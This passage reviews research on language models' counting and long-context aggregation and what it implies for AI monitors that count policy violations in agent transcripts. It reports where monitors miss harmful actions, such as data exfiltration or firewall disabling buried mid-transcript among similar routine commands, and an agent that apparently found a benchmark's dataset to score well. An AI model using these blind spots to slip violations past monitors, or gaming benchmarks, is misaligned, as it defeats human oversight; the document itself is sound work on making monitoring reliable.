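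Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, tested 205 models, including several of that year's leading ones. They asked each model to count the letters in a string of identical letters without using tools, and found the length up to which it gave the exact count more often than not. The median limit was 50 letters and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 96. Past the limit, accuracy collapsed within a narrow range of lengths, and many wrong answers followed a clear pattern. For example, Gemini 3.7 Flash's count was exactly 100 too low in 32 of 47 such errors.

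They also probed six newer open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Past each model's limit, the probe's reading still rose with the true count in the early layers, though more slowly, but fell in the last layer. When they mixed the target items with others, probes could read the count separately from the length, which answers part of the objection above. But the models' direct answers on these mixed sequences were right only 10% to 48% of the time, even at counts far below their limits for identical items. This result is more worrying for monitoring because mixed sequences are closer to a real transcript.

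Models can learn to count when counting helps them predict ordinary text. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model tracks the number of characters in the current line with vectors that lie along a curve, and uses them to place the line break. Keeping a tally of policy violations, by contrast, would help predict little ordinary text.

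### Counting in writing

A model can get around its fixed number of layers by writing out its reasoning. Zhang and colleagues explain that counting one item at a time requires an update for every item, and that a transformer can update its internal state only as many times in a single pass as it has layers. If the model writes "1. Paris, 2. Seoul", those words become part of its input, and all the layers run again for each new word. The text then serves as a running total, which the model can continue for as long as it can write.

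Shan and colleagues tested this on a task closer to a monitor's. They inserted sentences, each giving one city's score, at scattered points in essay passages and asked twelve small and mid-sized open models to count the inserted sentences. When the models answered directly, their median accuracy on 1,000-token passages was 100% with three inserted sentences, 30% with ten and 0% with twenty. Letting the models reason first raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model, averaged over passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens.

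When a model answers directly, some of its attention heads attend to all the records at once. When it reasons in writing, certain heads attend to the records one at a time, in order. In Qwen3-8B, a simple classifier identified which item the model had reached with 98% accuracy from the vectors of its written list, but with only 46% accuracy from the vectors of the original records. The model then takes the total from its own list. Erasing its vectors for the original records at that point left the model's accuracy at 97%, while erasing those for the written list cut it to 1%.

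The total can therefore be only as accurate as the list. To test what keeps the list in order, researchers copied Qwen3-8B's internal state from one item to the item before it. In 24 of 30 trials, the model then skipped a record and continued from the next one. A longer list is more likely to be missing an item. If each item has an independent 1% chance of being missed, a list of 12 items is complete 89% of the time and a list of 100 is complete 37% of the time. The chance of a miss also seems to rise with the length of the text. Gemma 4 E4B, reasoning in writing, counted five records correctly every time in passages of 1,000 tokens but only 43% of the time in passages of 20,000 tokens.

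Models can also add items that aren't there. When Yehudai and colleagues let Gemma 2, a small older model, reason step by step, it often inserted extra tokens into its reasoning or said it had run code when it hadn't.

A model can also run out of tokens before it finishes counting. In one of Dai and Fan's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted in prose although the prompt asked for a bare number, and a cap of 128 tokens cut off 400 of its 460 replies. Its measured counting limit was at most 65 items under that cap, compared with at least 320 under a cap of 8,192 tokens. A monitor that wrote 40 tokens about each of 300 violations would need 12,000 tokens, which exceeds even the larger cap.

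Reasoning helps much less when the items are identical. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off, and the median change in the counting limit was zero, although the median model wrote 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. The model can't use a note such as "a" to find where it left off, because the note could refer to any of several hundred places in the text, whereas "Seoul" refers to only one.

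Asking a model to list the items may improve its counting accuracy more than using a reasoning model. R1-Distill, a Qwen model trained on a reasoning model's output, still did much worse on odd-length lists than on even-length ones. But when Ait Hou and colleagues told three ordinary models to write out the items before giving the count, accuracy rose to 97–100%.

A model can also count in parts. Shan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hasani and colleagues, *Mechanistic interpretability of large-scale counting in LLMs through a system-2 strategy*, which examines how models combine partial counts when the input has marked sections. If each section had only about three items, the partial counts would be in the range where direct answers were reliable in Shan and colleagues' tests, but any errors in them would still add up.

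### Counting violations that all look different

None of these studies tested models on counting policy violations, so we can only infer how the results apply to monitors. Unlike the items in most of these tests, violations may have no words in common. For example, an agent may break a rule against destroying data three times by deleting a table, emptying a storage folder and overwriting a backup.

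If the model relies on averaging, it probably adds up how strongly each step resembles a violation. Suppose that in the 400-step transcript from the previous section, this resemblance averages 0.6 for the 12 violations and 0.02 for the 388 harmless steps. The tally is then 7.2 + 7.76, or about 15 instead of 12, even if the model would classify every step correctly when asked about it alone. Disguised violations would lower the tally, and a long stretch of slightly suspicious routine work would raise it.

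Limited room in the vectors should make it harder to count several kinds of violation at once, and hardest to rank them. Some indirect evidence suggests that a model's internal counts depend on what it is counting. Shan and colleagues trained a classifier on records about cities to read the total from a model's vectors. On records about flowers, the classifier's accuracy fell by 15 to 17 percentage points when the model answered directly, but by at most 2 points when the model had reasoned in writing.

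Over-squashing should be less of a problem when violations vary than when they are identical, because varied violations each leave a different trace. Any single violation will still have less influence on the answer in a longer text.

If the error arises when the model turns an internal count into a written number, the mistakes should reflect that model's biases, such as producing round or even numbers too often. A different model might make different mistakes, so a correction that works for one monitor may be wrong for its replacement.

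Written reasoning should work better on varied violations than on identical ones, because the monitor can give each varied violation a distinct name in its notes. It will probably still miss some or list some twice. But an agent stuck in a loop may send the same forbidden command eighty times, which is close to the string of identical letters on which written reasoning failed. If every step in the transcript has a number, the monitor can tell the repeats apart by writing "step 212" instead of quoting the command.

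## How well models aggregate over long texts

To show that a model can handle long texts, AI companies usually use tests of *retrieval*, in which the model has to find a particular passage. The best models now get nearly full marks on these tests, but they do much worse when an answer depends on hundreds of passages.

### Why finding one sentence doesn't test aggregation

In the standard retrieval test, *needle in a haystack*, a researcher plants a sentence in a long text and asks the model about it. The sentence might give the "special magic number" for the word "forest", and the model is asked for that number. Because the question shares its wording with the planted sentence, the model can answer by finding that one match and ignoring the rest of the text. To count the violations in a transcript, however, the model has to find every one, often without any shared wording, and a mistake about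 any of them changes the count.

A harder retrieval test called MRCR hides up to eight identical requests in a long conversation and asks for the reply to one of them, such as the fifth. GPT-6 Astra scored 100.0% on the eight-request version at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% at 512,000 to a million, according to OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 91.5% and 73.8%. This is a large improvement in retrieval, but the test never requires the model to keep track of more than eight items.

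Retrieval tests also usually guarantee that there is something to find. In *One ruler to measure them all*, Kim, Russell and colleagues (2025) told models that they could answer "none" if the planted sentence was missing. With this option, accuracy dropped at long lengths even when the text contained the sentence, because models often wrongly reported that it was absent. These were older models, such as o3-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, but every monitor has to handle texts where there may be nothing to find, since most transcripts contain no violation.

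RULER, a widely used set of 13 long-text tasks from 2024, includes two aggregation tasks. In one, the model names the ten most common words in a long list, and in the other, it names the most frequent words in a text. Neither requires an exact count. In the first task, the common words appear 30 times each and the others 3 times, so a rough tally is enough to separate them. When Kim and colleagues changed these counts to 20 and 10, none of the models they tested scored above 1%.

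RULER's overall score can also hide poor aggregation, because eight of the 13 tasks are needle tasks. In *Trained Agentic Context Management*, Sandlund (2026) trained a small model that scored 0.858 out of 1 on RULER at 320,000 tokens. It was perfect on the needle tasks but scored only 0.18 on naming the ten most common words, down from 1.00 at 10,000 tokens.

### Oolong

*OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, November 2025) introduced a benchmark made up entirely of aggregation questions, with one synthetic set and one set based on real conversations.

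For the synthetic set, the researchers took ten public collections of short texts labeled by category, such as spam and ordinary text messages, positive and negative app reviews, and quiz questions sorted by topic. They used two collections for development and eight for the test. To make each test document, they joined items from one collection until the text reached a chosen length. At 128,000 tokens, a document holds about 330 film reviews or 3,200 quiz questions. Each item has a date and a user ID but no category label, so the model has to work out the category. The researchers also chose a new mix of categories for each document so that a model couldn't guess the answer from the usual proportions.

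There are three types of question, and each resembles something a monitor might have to report:

| Type | Example from Oolong | A monitor's version |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Is "spam" more common than "not spam"? | Did the agent break rule A more often than rule B? |
| User | Which user has the most negative reviews? | Which of 50 agents broke the rule most often? |
| Timeline | Was "spam" more common before or after a given date? | Did violations increase after the policy changed? |

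The real set uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which actors play Dungeons & Dragons. Fans have recorded the dice rolls and spells in each episode, and their records supply the correct answers. The questions include how many rolls an episode contains, how many came up 1 or 20, and which spell came last in each episode. An episode averages 55K tokens, and the longest inputs combine 24 episodes and total 1.3 million tokens. The players may discuss one spell for many turns, return to it an hour later or decide it never happened, so the text doesn't divide neatly into separate items.

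The table shows scores out of 100 for five of the nine models, as of November 2025.

| Model | Synthetic, 8K | Synthetic, 32K | Synthetic, 128K | Real, 55K | Real, 118K | Real, 175K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 | 58.7 | 45.7 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 33.0 | 26.7 |
| o3 | 86.8 | 63.2 | 37.5 | 50.6 | 33.6 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 56.8 | 25.1 | 60.1 | 50.8 | 47.9 |
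| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.9 | 12.9 | 11.9 | 47.9 | 27.4 | 20.8 |

No model scored 50 or higher on the synthetic set at 128K, although all of them accept inputs that long. The ranking at 8K is also a poor predictor of the ranking at 128K. Gemini 2.5 Pro was first of these five at 8K and fourth at 128K, while Claude Sonnet 4 went from fourth to first. Someone choosing a monitor should therefore test it at the length of their own transcripts.

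Timeline questions were the hardest for every model. To answer one, a model has to label each item, work out whether it falls before or after a date, and compare the two tallies. This is a reason to distrust a monitor's single-pass verdict that an agent's behaviour got worse over time.

### Runs that never reached an answer

Some of the low scores come from models that reached their output limit before answering. Gemini 2.5 Pro increasingly did so while still reasoning about long synthetic documents. Google's interface then returned nothing, which counted as zero, and by 256K tokens the model scored below random guessing. Its better results on the real set suggest that the problem was partly due to its lengthy reasoning about each item.

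DeepSeek-R1 had the same problem much earlier. Bertsch and colleagues had GPT-5-nano check 2,400 of its reasoning traces. GPT-5-nano judged that 60% contained no answer, 64% broke off mid-sentence, and 17% discussed whether the task was feasible. It probably mislabeled some traces, but the overall picture is plausible. A document with 3,200 quiz questions would need about 32,000 tokens of notes at ten tokens per question.

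A missing answer is less dangerous than a wrong total, as long as the software around the monitor detects it. It becomes dangerous when the software treats an empty reply as "no violations found" or takes the last number in an unfinished tally as the total. Oolong's scoring software does the second when a reply breaks off, which is reasonable for a benchmark but would be a bad idea in a monitor.

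GPT-5-nano was the only model the researchers tested at two reasoning settings. High effort improved its scores on short documents but made little difference beyond 64K tokens, and at 256K on the synthetic set it did slightly worse than low effort. The researchers suggest that extra effort helps while the model still has room to write down a label for every item. That fits the earlier finding that models counting in writing rely on the list they write out. But GPT-5-nano was the smallest of the GPT-5 models, and a larger one might use the extra effort better.

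### Perfect labels hardly helped

In Oolong's most useful experiment for monitoring, the researchers printed the correct category next to every item. The model only had to find the relevant items and add them up, without judging whether a message was spam.

Printing the labels in the text raised the scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano by between 0.8 and 10.9 points. The gain wasn't consistently larger on longer documents, as it would have been if labelling mistakes accumulated with length. Even with the largest gain, GPT-5 would have scored about 57 at 128K tokens, whereas a simple script that tallied the printed labels would score 100. Most of the loss therefore came from finding and combining the labels.

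Labelling is harder for monitors than it is in Oolong. Oolong's items are easy to label by design, because the researchers removed any that two weaker models both got wrong. Nobody can remove the ambiguous steps from an agent's transcript, so a monitor has to judge those steps as well as handle all of Oolong's difficulties with combining labels.

### How the scoring rule treats large counts

When the answer is a number, Oolong gives partial credit according to the size of the error:

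score = 0.75^|correct answer − model's answer|

An error of 1 scores 0.75, an error of 3 scores 0.42 and an error of 10 scores 0.06, regardless of how large the correct answer is. A model that answers 990 when the correct count is 1,000 is off by 1% and scores 0.06, while a model that answers 9 instead of 10 is off by 10% and scores 0.75.

Scores on numerical questions can therefore fall with length even if the model's relative accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model's counts are always 5% off, and half the app reviews in each document are positive. In an 8K document with about 160 reviews, the model would miss the number of positive reviews by 4 and score 0.32. In a 128K document with about 2,500 reviews, it would miss by more than 60 and score nearly zero.

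This problem doesn't affect questions whose answer is a category, a user, a date or a comparison such as "more common than", because the model gets full credit for a right answer and none for a wrong one. Only one of the four basic counting questions and a minority of the user and timeline questions have numerical answers. If about a quarter of the synthetic questions are numerical, the rule could explain at most 25 of the 39 points that GPT-5 lost between 8K and 128K, and probably far fewer. The real set seems to have a larger share of numerical questions, so the rule may matter more there.

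An Oolong score also can't be converted into a margin of error. A model that scores 46 might be far off half the time or slightly off nearly every time. Frequent small errors would be acceptable for estimating roughly what share of code changes an agent left untested, but not for enforcing a limit of three violations.

### Newer models

Sandlund tested GPT-5.4 in October 2026 at medium reasoning effort, with the whole document in its context window. The table shows its scores out of 100 on both benchmarks.

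| Length in tokens | 10K | 20K | 40K | 80K | 160K | 320K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | 95.4 | 93.8 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 92.9 | 95.4 |
| Oolong, synthetic set | 71.8 | 66.6 | 60.0 | 53.9 | 55.6 | 47.9 |
| Random guessing on Oolong | 22.6 | 22.5 | 18.4 | 18.1 | 19.1 | 16.1 |

GPT-5.4 did as well at 320K as at 10K on RULER, but lost a third of its score over the same range on Oolong. Each Oolong score is based on only 30 questions and could easily be off by 15 points, so the small rise at 160K isn't meaningful. The overall decline is more convincing because it runs through six lengths. It's harder to say whether GPT-5.4 is better than GPT-5, which scored higher at 8K than GPT-5.4 did at 10K. Sandlund generated new questions, with equal numbers of the three types, and the change in questions could explain the gap.

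*LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, September 2026) reports the newest Oolong score for a leading model. GPT-5.6 Sol, reading directly, got 64% on 50 synthetic questions at 128K. With so few questions, the margin of error is about 13 points either way, but the score is probably a real improvement on the 46 that GPT-5 got ten months earlier.

No Oolong scores seem to have appeared for GPT-6, the Claude 5 series or Gemini 4. The closest substitute for Claude is GraphWalks, in which a model reads a long list of links between points and must name every point that meets a condition. According to Agentpedia, an online guide to AI tools, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 at 256K tokens and 79.4 at a million in Anthropic's June 2026 system card, on the version that requires following links outwards step by step. The older Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. On a simpler version, where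 the model only lists the points that link directly to a given one, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens. The newest models are getting better at collecting complete sets from very long texts, but they still lose accuracy when the task has several stages.

Pham and colleagues also built four new tasks that require complete answers, one of which is close to a monitor's job. The model reads 700 memos and has to name the 15 that contradict something elsewhere in the collection. For example, one memo might put a course's teacher in a Friday afternoon meeting, while two others together place her somewhere else. GPT-5.6 Sol named exactly the right 15 in 44% of cases. The scoring is all or nothing, so a model that had an independent 95% chance of catching each memo and never named a wrong one would still get all 15 only 46% of the time. A monitor that good would be very useful for finding violations,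 but it would report the wrong total more than half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 60% across the four tasks when reading directly, compared with 10% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 9.5% for GLM-5.3. Companies often use cheaper models as monitors, and these results suggest that doing so can greatly reduce accuracy on questions that require a complete list.

Several systems raise such scores by changing how the model works through the text. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), GPT-5 scored 59.2% on Oolong when it read whole documents and 81.4% when software let it call further copies of itself. Sandlund's small model matched GPT-5.4 on documents longer than 40K tokens by splitting them up. The direct-reading scores are still the relevant ones for a monitor that works in a single pass.

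### When a model recognises the test

Oolong's source texts have been public for years, so a model may have seen them in training. Ehrlich and Blackman noticed this in February 2026 when they compared two coding agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, one of them their own company's product (*LCM*, 2026). They used the part of Oolong made up of quiz questions. In one run at 131K tokens, the model wrote that it had matched all 3,182 questions to the original labelled dataset and that exactly 521 of them belonged to the category "entity".

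Ehrlich and Blackman attribute this result to memory. But the agent in that run could use a terminal, and a perfect match on 3,182 questions suggests instead that the agent had found a copy of the dataset. In either case, the answer doesn't show how well the model can count in a text it hasn't seen before.

They excluded every task in which the reasoning suggested the model had recognised the text. This lowered the average score of Claude Code, the rival agent, from 72.0 to 70.3 and raised their own product's from 74.3 to 74.8. The correction is incomplete, because a model can recognise a text without mentioning it. They also couldn't apply it to Opus 4.6 reading the documents directly, since they had no reasoning traces for those runs. Opus's scores fell steeply beyond 65K tokens, to below 20 at the longest lengths, so recognition can't have helped it much there.

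A model that remembers the category of every quiz question is in the same position as one that can read the category on the page, so the experiment with printed labels shows roughly how much memory could help in a single pass. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was at most 11 points. Memorised answers to whole questions would help more, and a model could have memorised them because Bertsch and colleagues published their data. Generating new documents, as Sandlund did, protects against memorised answers but not memorised labels. Ehrlich and Blackman recommend tests that generate both the texts and the questions from scratch.

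A company's own transcripts shouldn't have this problem, unless it has trained the monitor on them. If recognition inflates benchmark scores, a monitor will do somewhat worse on real transcripts than its score suggests.

### The number of items matters more than the length

Oolong can't easily separate the effects of text length and item count, because its longer documents also contain more items. HoloBench, a 2025 benchmark, varies the two independently. Its questions resemble database queries, but the information is spread through ordinary text. *Holistic Reasoning with Long-Context LMs*, the paper that introduced it, reports that accuracy depended more on the amount of relevant information than on the length of the text, and even more on the complexity of the question.

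Models found a maximum or minimum more accurately than they combined many pieces of information, and their accuracy fell less as texts got longer. This makes sense because a model finding the largest refund can ignore every smaller one, while a model adding up refunds has to include them all. A monitor may therefore be reliable when asked for an agent's largest refund but unreliable when asked for the total refunded, even in the same transcript.

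Counting distinct items, as in "How many different customers' files did the agent open?", is harder still, because the model has to remember which customers it has already counted. *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (July 2026) tested a Qwen model and a Gemma model on such questions. When they answered directly from the full text, they scored 63 and 56 percentage points lower, respectively, than when separate software kept the tally. Written reasoning raised the Qwen model's accuracy by about 2 points and lowered the Gemma model's by about 7.

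In *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (October 2026), Yang, Xue and colleagues found the same pattern in agents' own records. They define a question's *aggregation load* as the number of events its answer combines. In a 150-step history, a question about one step has a load of 1, while a question about how often the agent took each type of action has a load of 150. Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model from 2025, miscounted five of the eight types of action when it read one such history in full.

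In a more controlled test, they asked for counts that they could check against the raw logs. Given the full history, Qwen3-32B counted correctly in all histories where the event occurred 14 times, but in only 80% of those where it occurred 53 times. An error rate of about 0.4% per event is enough to cause this drop if errors are independent, as Shan and colleagues also assume. At that rate, accuracy would fall to 53% at 150 events.

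Yang and colleagues also separated load from length, using a system that picks out relevant steps and shows them to the model word for word. On histories short enough to fit, at most 24,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 82% on low-load questions to 43% on high-load ones. On longer histories, accuracy on low-load questions was still 68%, so a heavy load reduced accuracy more than a long history did. The loads are estimates, because a model wrote the queries that selected the events, but the controlled test supports the same conclusion. Larger models and models trained to reason showed the same decline.

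### Locating an item by position

Monitors also have to report where things happened. *The Position Curse* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, May 2026) showed that models have trouble with this even in very short lists. Claude Opus 4.6 misidentified the second-to-last letter in a four-letter list 27% of the time. Given two lines of code, it usually misidentified the second-to-last line, which was also the first.

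Counting backwards was much harder than counting forwards. In lists of 20 letters, Qwen3.5-9B found the item at a given position 84% of the time when counting from the start and 16% of the time when counting from the end. It also had trouble finding an item relative to another, as in "two places after X", but it almost always gave the correct length of these lists. In the studies described earlier, other models failed to count lists of eleven words, but those models were older, and Zhang and colleagues gave three worked examples in every prompt.

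Reasoning helped some models, but not the smallest ones. With up to 256 tokens of written reasoning, the average accuracy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rose from 63% to 94%, though the model still made frequent mistakes when counting from the end.

A correct total is therefore weak evidence that a monitor can identify which steps it counted. Instructions such as "check the last ten steps" or "report the step after the third warning" are also risky. Numbering the steps should help too, because the monitor can copy a step's number instead of working out its position.

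### How agent transcripts differ from these tests

Violations are usually much rarer than the categories in Oolong. If a transcript has 12 violations among 400 steps, a monitor has to add up only 12 events, which is within the range where Qwen3-32B made no mistakes on agent histories. For rare violations, then, the main difficulty may be finding and judging them, and adding them up may be fairly reliable. Aggregation is less reliable when a verdict depends on routine actions. To report what share of its 300 code changes an agent submitted without running the tests, a monitor has to keep track of all 300, and the evidence suggests that a single pass will often get this wrong.

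Steps in a transcript are also longer than most of Oolong's items. A transcript of 500,000 tokens might have 1,000 steps, while a synthetic document a quarter of that length can have 3,000 items. If the number of items matters more than the length, Oolong scores at 128K could underestimate how well models would do on some transcripts. But the evidence in a step can be deep inside a tool result of 20,000 tokens, which is never the case for a quiz question.

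The items in the synthetic set are independent, so a model can label each one without reading the others. An agent's steps often depend on earlier ones. Whether a deletion broke the rules may depend on permission a user gave 200 steps earlier, and a retry or a progress note may refer to an action the monitor has already counted. The *Critical Role* transcripts are more like agents' transcripts in this respect. GPT-5 scored 58.7 on single episodes of about 55K tokens and 61.2 on synthetic documents of 64K, although an episode contains far fewer rolls and spells than a synthetic document of that size contains items. Events that people mention repeatedly, revise or take back seem to be harder to count than separate messages, and agents' transcripts contain many such events.

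## How often monitors miss a single violation in a long transcript

A monitor can't count a violation it doesn't detect, and when violations are rare, misses probably matter more than counting errors. The simplest way to measure misses is to place one harmful action in a transcript, add more and more routine work around it, and check whether the monitor still flags it.

### Harmful commands among 800,000 tokens of routine work

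In May 2026, Martin and Roger ran this test in *Classifier Context Rot* on three leading models of the time, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The routine work came from one author's sessions with Claude Code. In the easier version, they took a clean session and added a plainly harmful command to one of the agent's terminal commands, which either sent the user's data to an outside address or downloaded and ran a script. For the subtler version, they took transcripts of an agent maliciously disabling a firewall from MonitorBench, an existing set of monitoring tests, and added clean sessions either before them or both before and after.

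The monitors' instructions resembled those Anthropic uses for offline monitoring. They listed the kinds of harm to look for and required "true" or "false" on the first line of the answer. Martin and Roger adjusted the wording for each model until it flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts, so no monitor could score well by flagging everything.

When 800,000 tokens of harmless activity preceded the firewall transcripts, the models missed the harmful action 2 to 30 times as often as without it. The plainly harmful commands also became much harder to detect in long transcripts, and no model caught all of them.

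These multipliers show the factor by which a monitor's miss rate rises as the transcript grows, but not how high the rate is at either length. A miss rate can rise thirtyfold only if it starts at 3.3% or lower. A monitor whose miss rate goes from 3% to 90% has a multiplier of 30, while one that goes from 40% to 80% has a multiplier of only 2, even though it is far worse on short transcripts and nearly as bad on long ones.

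The results are also a poor basis for ranking the three models. Martin and Roger tuned each prompt separately and did not measure the false positive rates precisely, so a model that seems to catch more violations may only flag transcripts more readily. They consider comparisons of one model at different transcript lengths more reliable, since the prompt stays the same.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, whose detection rates may fall less as transcripts get longer. Their better retrieval scores are only weak evidence of this, because a retrieval question describes the passage to find, while a monitor has to find a harmful command without an exact description of it.

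### Position and reasoning

Monitors had the most trouble with harmful actions in the middle of a transcript. In one test, Martin and Roger put 500,000 tokens of routine work before the firewall transcript and 100,000 after it, so the harmful action came about five sixths of the way through. Without extended thinking, in which a model reasons in writing before it answers, detection fell to 5%, which shows that a violation can be hard to find even well past the midpoint. The text after it seems to matter a great deal, because models recognised the plainly harmful commands when the transcript ended straight after them.

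Uneven recall of this kind can create a false trend, in this case an apparent dip in violations halfway through a transcript.

Opus 4.6 with extended thinking lost much less recall in the same test. The answer format probably explains the difference. Without extended thinking, a monitor that must begin its answer with "true" or "false" has to judge 600,000 tokens before writing anything. With extended thinking, it can first go back over suspicious steps one at a time.

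More reasoning usually raised recall. However, Opus 4.6 did not use a larger thinking budget when it had one, and a larger budget did not improve GPT-5.4's recall on the firewall transcripts that began with routine work. Raising the reasoning limit is therefore worth trying, but someone should check how many tokens the monitor actually uses.

### Repeated checks, reminders and training

Martin and Roger tried three remedies. In the first, the monitor reads the transcript many times, each time from the start to a later point, so that any harmful action is near the end of what it reads in at least one check. More frequent checks caught more harmful actions. This method can't have lower recall than a single pass, because the last check covers the whole transcript.

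However, rereading the transcript so far at every check quickly increases the number of tokens the monitor reads. Suppose a transcript has 1,000 actions and 500,000 tokens. Checking after every action means reading about 250 million tokens, or 500 times as many as in a single pass. Checking after every fiftieth action means reading 5.25 million, or about ten times as many, and each action still falls within the last 25,000 or so tokens of the text read at one of the checks. Martin and Roger considered checking less often in this way, an approach Anthropic describes in its sabotage risk report.

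Each extra check is also another chance for a false alarm, although the checks read mostly the same text and will tend to agree.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) compared monitors that looked for errors in a complete piece of written reasoning with monitors that gave a verdict after each step, without seeing later steps. The step-by-step monitors missed slightly more, 42% against 38% on average. A flag at any step counted as a flag on the whole piece, and the rate of false flags varied widely by model. The weakest monitor, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, wrongly flagged 82% of the sound pieces, while Claude Fable 5 wrongly flagged only about 3%. Hiding the later steps probably hurt the step-by-step monitors, and Martin and Roger's method avoids that by ending with the full transcript.

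Repeated checks also can't count violations if the monitor answers only "true" or "false". A violation at step 100 is still in the text at every later check, so the monitor should keep answering "true", and a second violation at step 600 doesn't change that answer. To count both, the monitor has to report the step number of each violation, and software has to merge repeated reports of the same one.

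The second remedy was a reminder, inserted after every tool call, to look for malicious actions. Reminders need only one pass. They helped with the plainly harmful commands, but not with the firewall transcripts when there were 300,000 tokens of routine work on each side of the violation. A plausible explanation is that a reminder helps a monitor detect commands that are easy to recognise as harmful, but doesn't help it judge whether switching off a firewall was justified, which depends on the surrounding task as well as the command.

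For the third remedy, Martin and Roger fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an older model, on texts of 65,000 tokens. One training set contained real transcripts with one-line harmful commands added. The model became much better at finding these commands, but its improvement on the firewall transcripts was not statistically significant. The other set contained artificial records, such as a company's spending approvals, with a policy stating who needed permission for what. Training on these records helped slightly with the one-line commands but made the model worse on the firewall transcripts, and using more varied records did not help.

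Martin and Roger suspect that the first training set mainly taught the model to notice terminal commands that looked out of place. Still, the gain shows that training can improve the model's performance on long texts, so better training data might help more. For now, a company that trains its own monitor should test it on kinds of violation absent from the training data.

All of these tests used harmful actions confined to a short stretch of the transcript. Martin and Roger did not test violations spread over many steps, which they expect could be even harder to detect.

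### Long transcripts and crowded ones

Adding routine work to a transcript makes it longer and also adds hundreds of commands that look much like the harmful one. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) separates these two effects in a simple retrieval task, where a model reads a list of named values and has to give one of them. The researchers filled the rest of the text with either neutral material or statements in the same format as the answer, at lengths from 512 to 32,000 tokens.

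At equal length, the damage depended on what the added text contained. The most harmful additions were statements that gave a second, conflicting value for the name in the question. One such statement multiplied the model's loss, a measure of how little probability it assigns to the right answer, by between 9 and 110. Adding more of these statements did more damage, even at the same length.

This task is much simpler than monitoring, and its texts were far shorter than Martin and Roger's. But the results suggest that length alone doesn't reliably predict how difficult a transcript will be. A monitor looking for an unauthorised firewall change may do worse on 50,000 tokens of legitimate firewall maintenance than on 200,000 tokens of unrelated work. They also suggest that a test should use routine transcripts from the company's own agents as filler, since text from books or websites would probably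 make the monitor seem more accurate than it is.

Results are similar in studies where a model reads an agent's failed run and has to name the step that caused the failure. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports that average accuracy across seven models fell as runs got longer. The failed runs it examined in detail contained 7.6 errors on average, only one of which was critical, and longer runs contained more errors. A longer run therefore gives the model more errors that it could mistake for the critical one, as well as more text to read.

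Accuracy can fall steeply as runs get longer. With the open model GLM-5.2, the best method in *DeFA* (2026) named the right step in 45.8% of runs with 11 to 32 steps, but in only 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130. Having more steps to choose from explains only a little of the drop, because a random guess would be right less than 10% of the time even in the shorter runs. A monitor's task is easier in one respect, since it can flag every violation without deciding which one mattered most. It would face the same difficulty if the policy required it to identify the action that started an incident.

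When models label the steps of a transcript, some of their errors lean towards missing violations. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) had 20 models label every step in 1,000 agent runs as good, neutral or bad. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, agreed with human experts on 81.6% of steps but correctly identified the first error in only 65.8% of runs. Both it and the best open model labelled too many steps good. A monitor with the same tendency will undercount violations for reasons unrelated to transcript length.

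### How much history to show the judge

If the surrounding text causes misses, a monitor might do better with less of it. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested this on short coding runs of 3 to 20 steps. Language models wrote the runs based on 127 patterns of harmful behaviour, and the researchers marked the step where each rogue agent first broke the rules. The main judge, GPT-4.1-mini, read each run one step at a time, with the previous five steps as context.

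Their main measure concerns timing:

early intervention rate = rogue runs first flagged at the rogue step or up to 3 steps later ÷ rogue runs flagged at any point

Neither number includes runs that the judge misses, so a judge that flagged only one rogue run in ten, but always promptly, would get a perfect score. A flag raised before the rogue step gets no credit, although the run still counts as flagged.

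| What varied | Early intervention rate |
|---|---|
| Run of 3–8 steps | 0.71 |
| Run of 9–14 steps | 0.59 |
| Run of 15–20 steps | 0.47 |
| Judge sees only the current step | 0.52 |
| Judge also sees 3 earlier steps | 0.56 |
| Judge also sees 5 earlier steps | 0.59 |
| Judge also sees all earlier steps | 0.55 |
| Rogue step in the first quarter of the run | 0.68 |
| Rogue step in the middle half | 0.59 |
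| Rogue step in the last quarter | 0.49 |

The measure favours short runs, so the fall from 0.71 to 0.47 may overstate the effect of length. The rogue step was never the first, so a flag can come at most three steps late in a run of five steps, but up to 18 steps late in a run of 20. When Felicia and colleagues allowed a delay of ten steps instead of three, the overall rate rose from 0.59 to 0.91, so the judge eventually flagged most of these runs. Late flags are a serious problem for a system that has to stop an agent, but matter much less when someone counts violations afterwards.

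The drop from 0.68 to 0.49 across positions is evidence of early false alarms, and doesn't show that judges overlook late violations. When a violation falls in the last quarter of a run this short, only a few steps remain, so almost no flag can come too late. Most of the lost credit must therefore come from flags that the judge raised before the agent had done anything wrong.

The comparison of histories is more useful for counting because it includes recall. Recall was 58% with no history, 60% with three earlier steps, 62% with five, and 60% with the whole run. Five steps gave the best recall and the best early intervention rate, but the advantage is small. Each early intervention rate is based on about 390 flagged runs, so it could be off by about five points either way.

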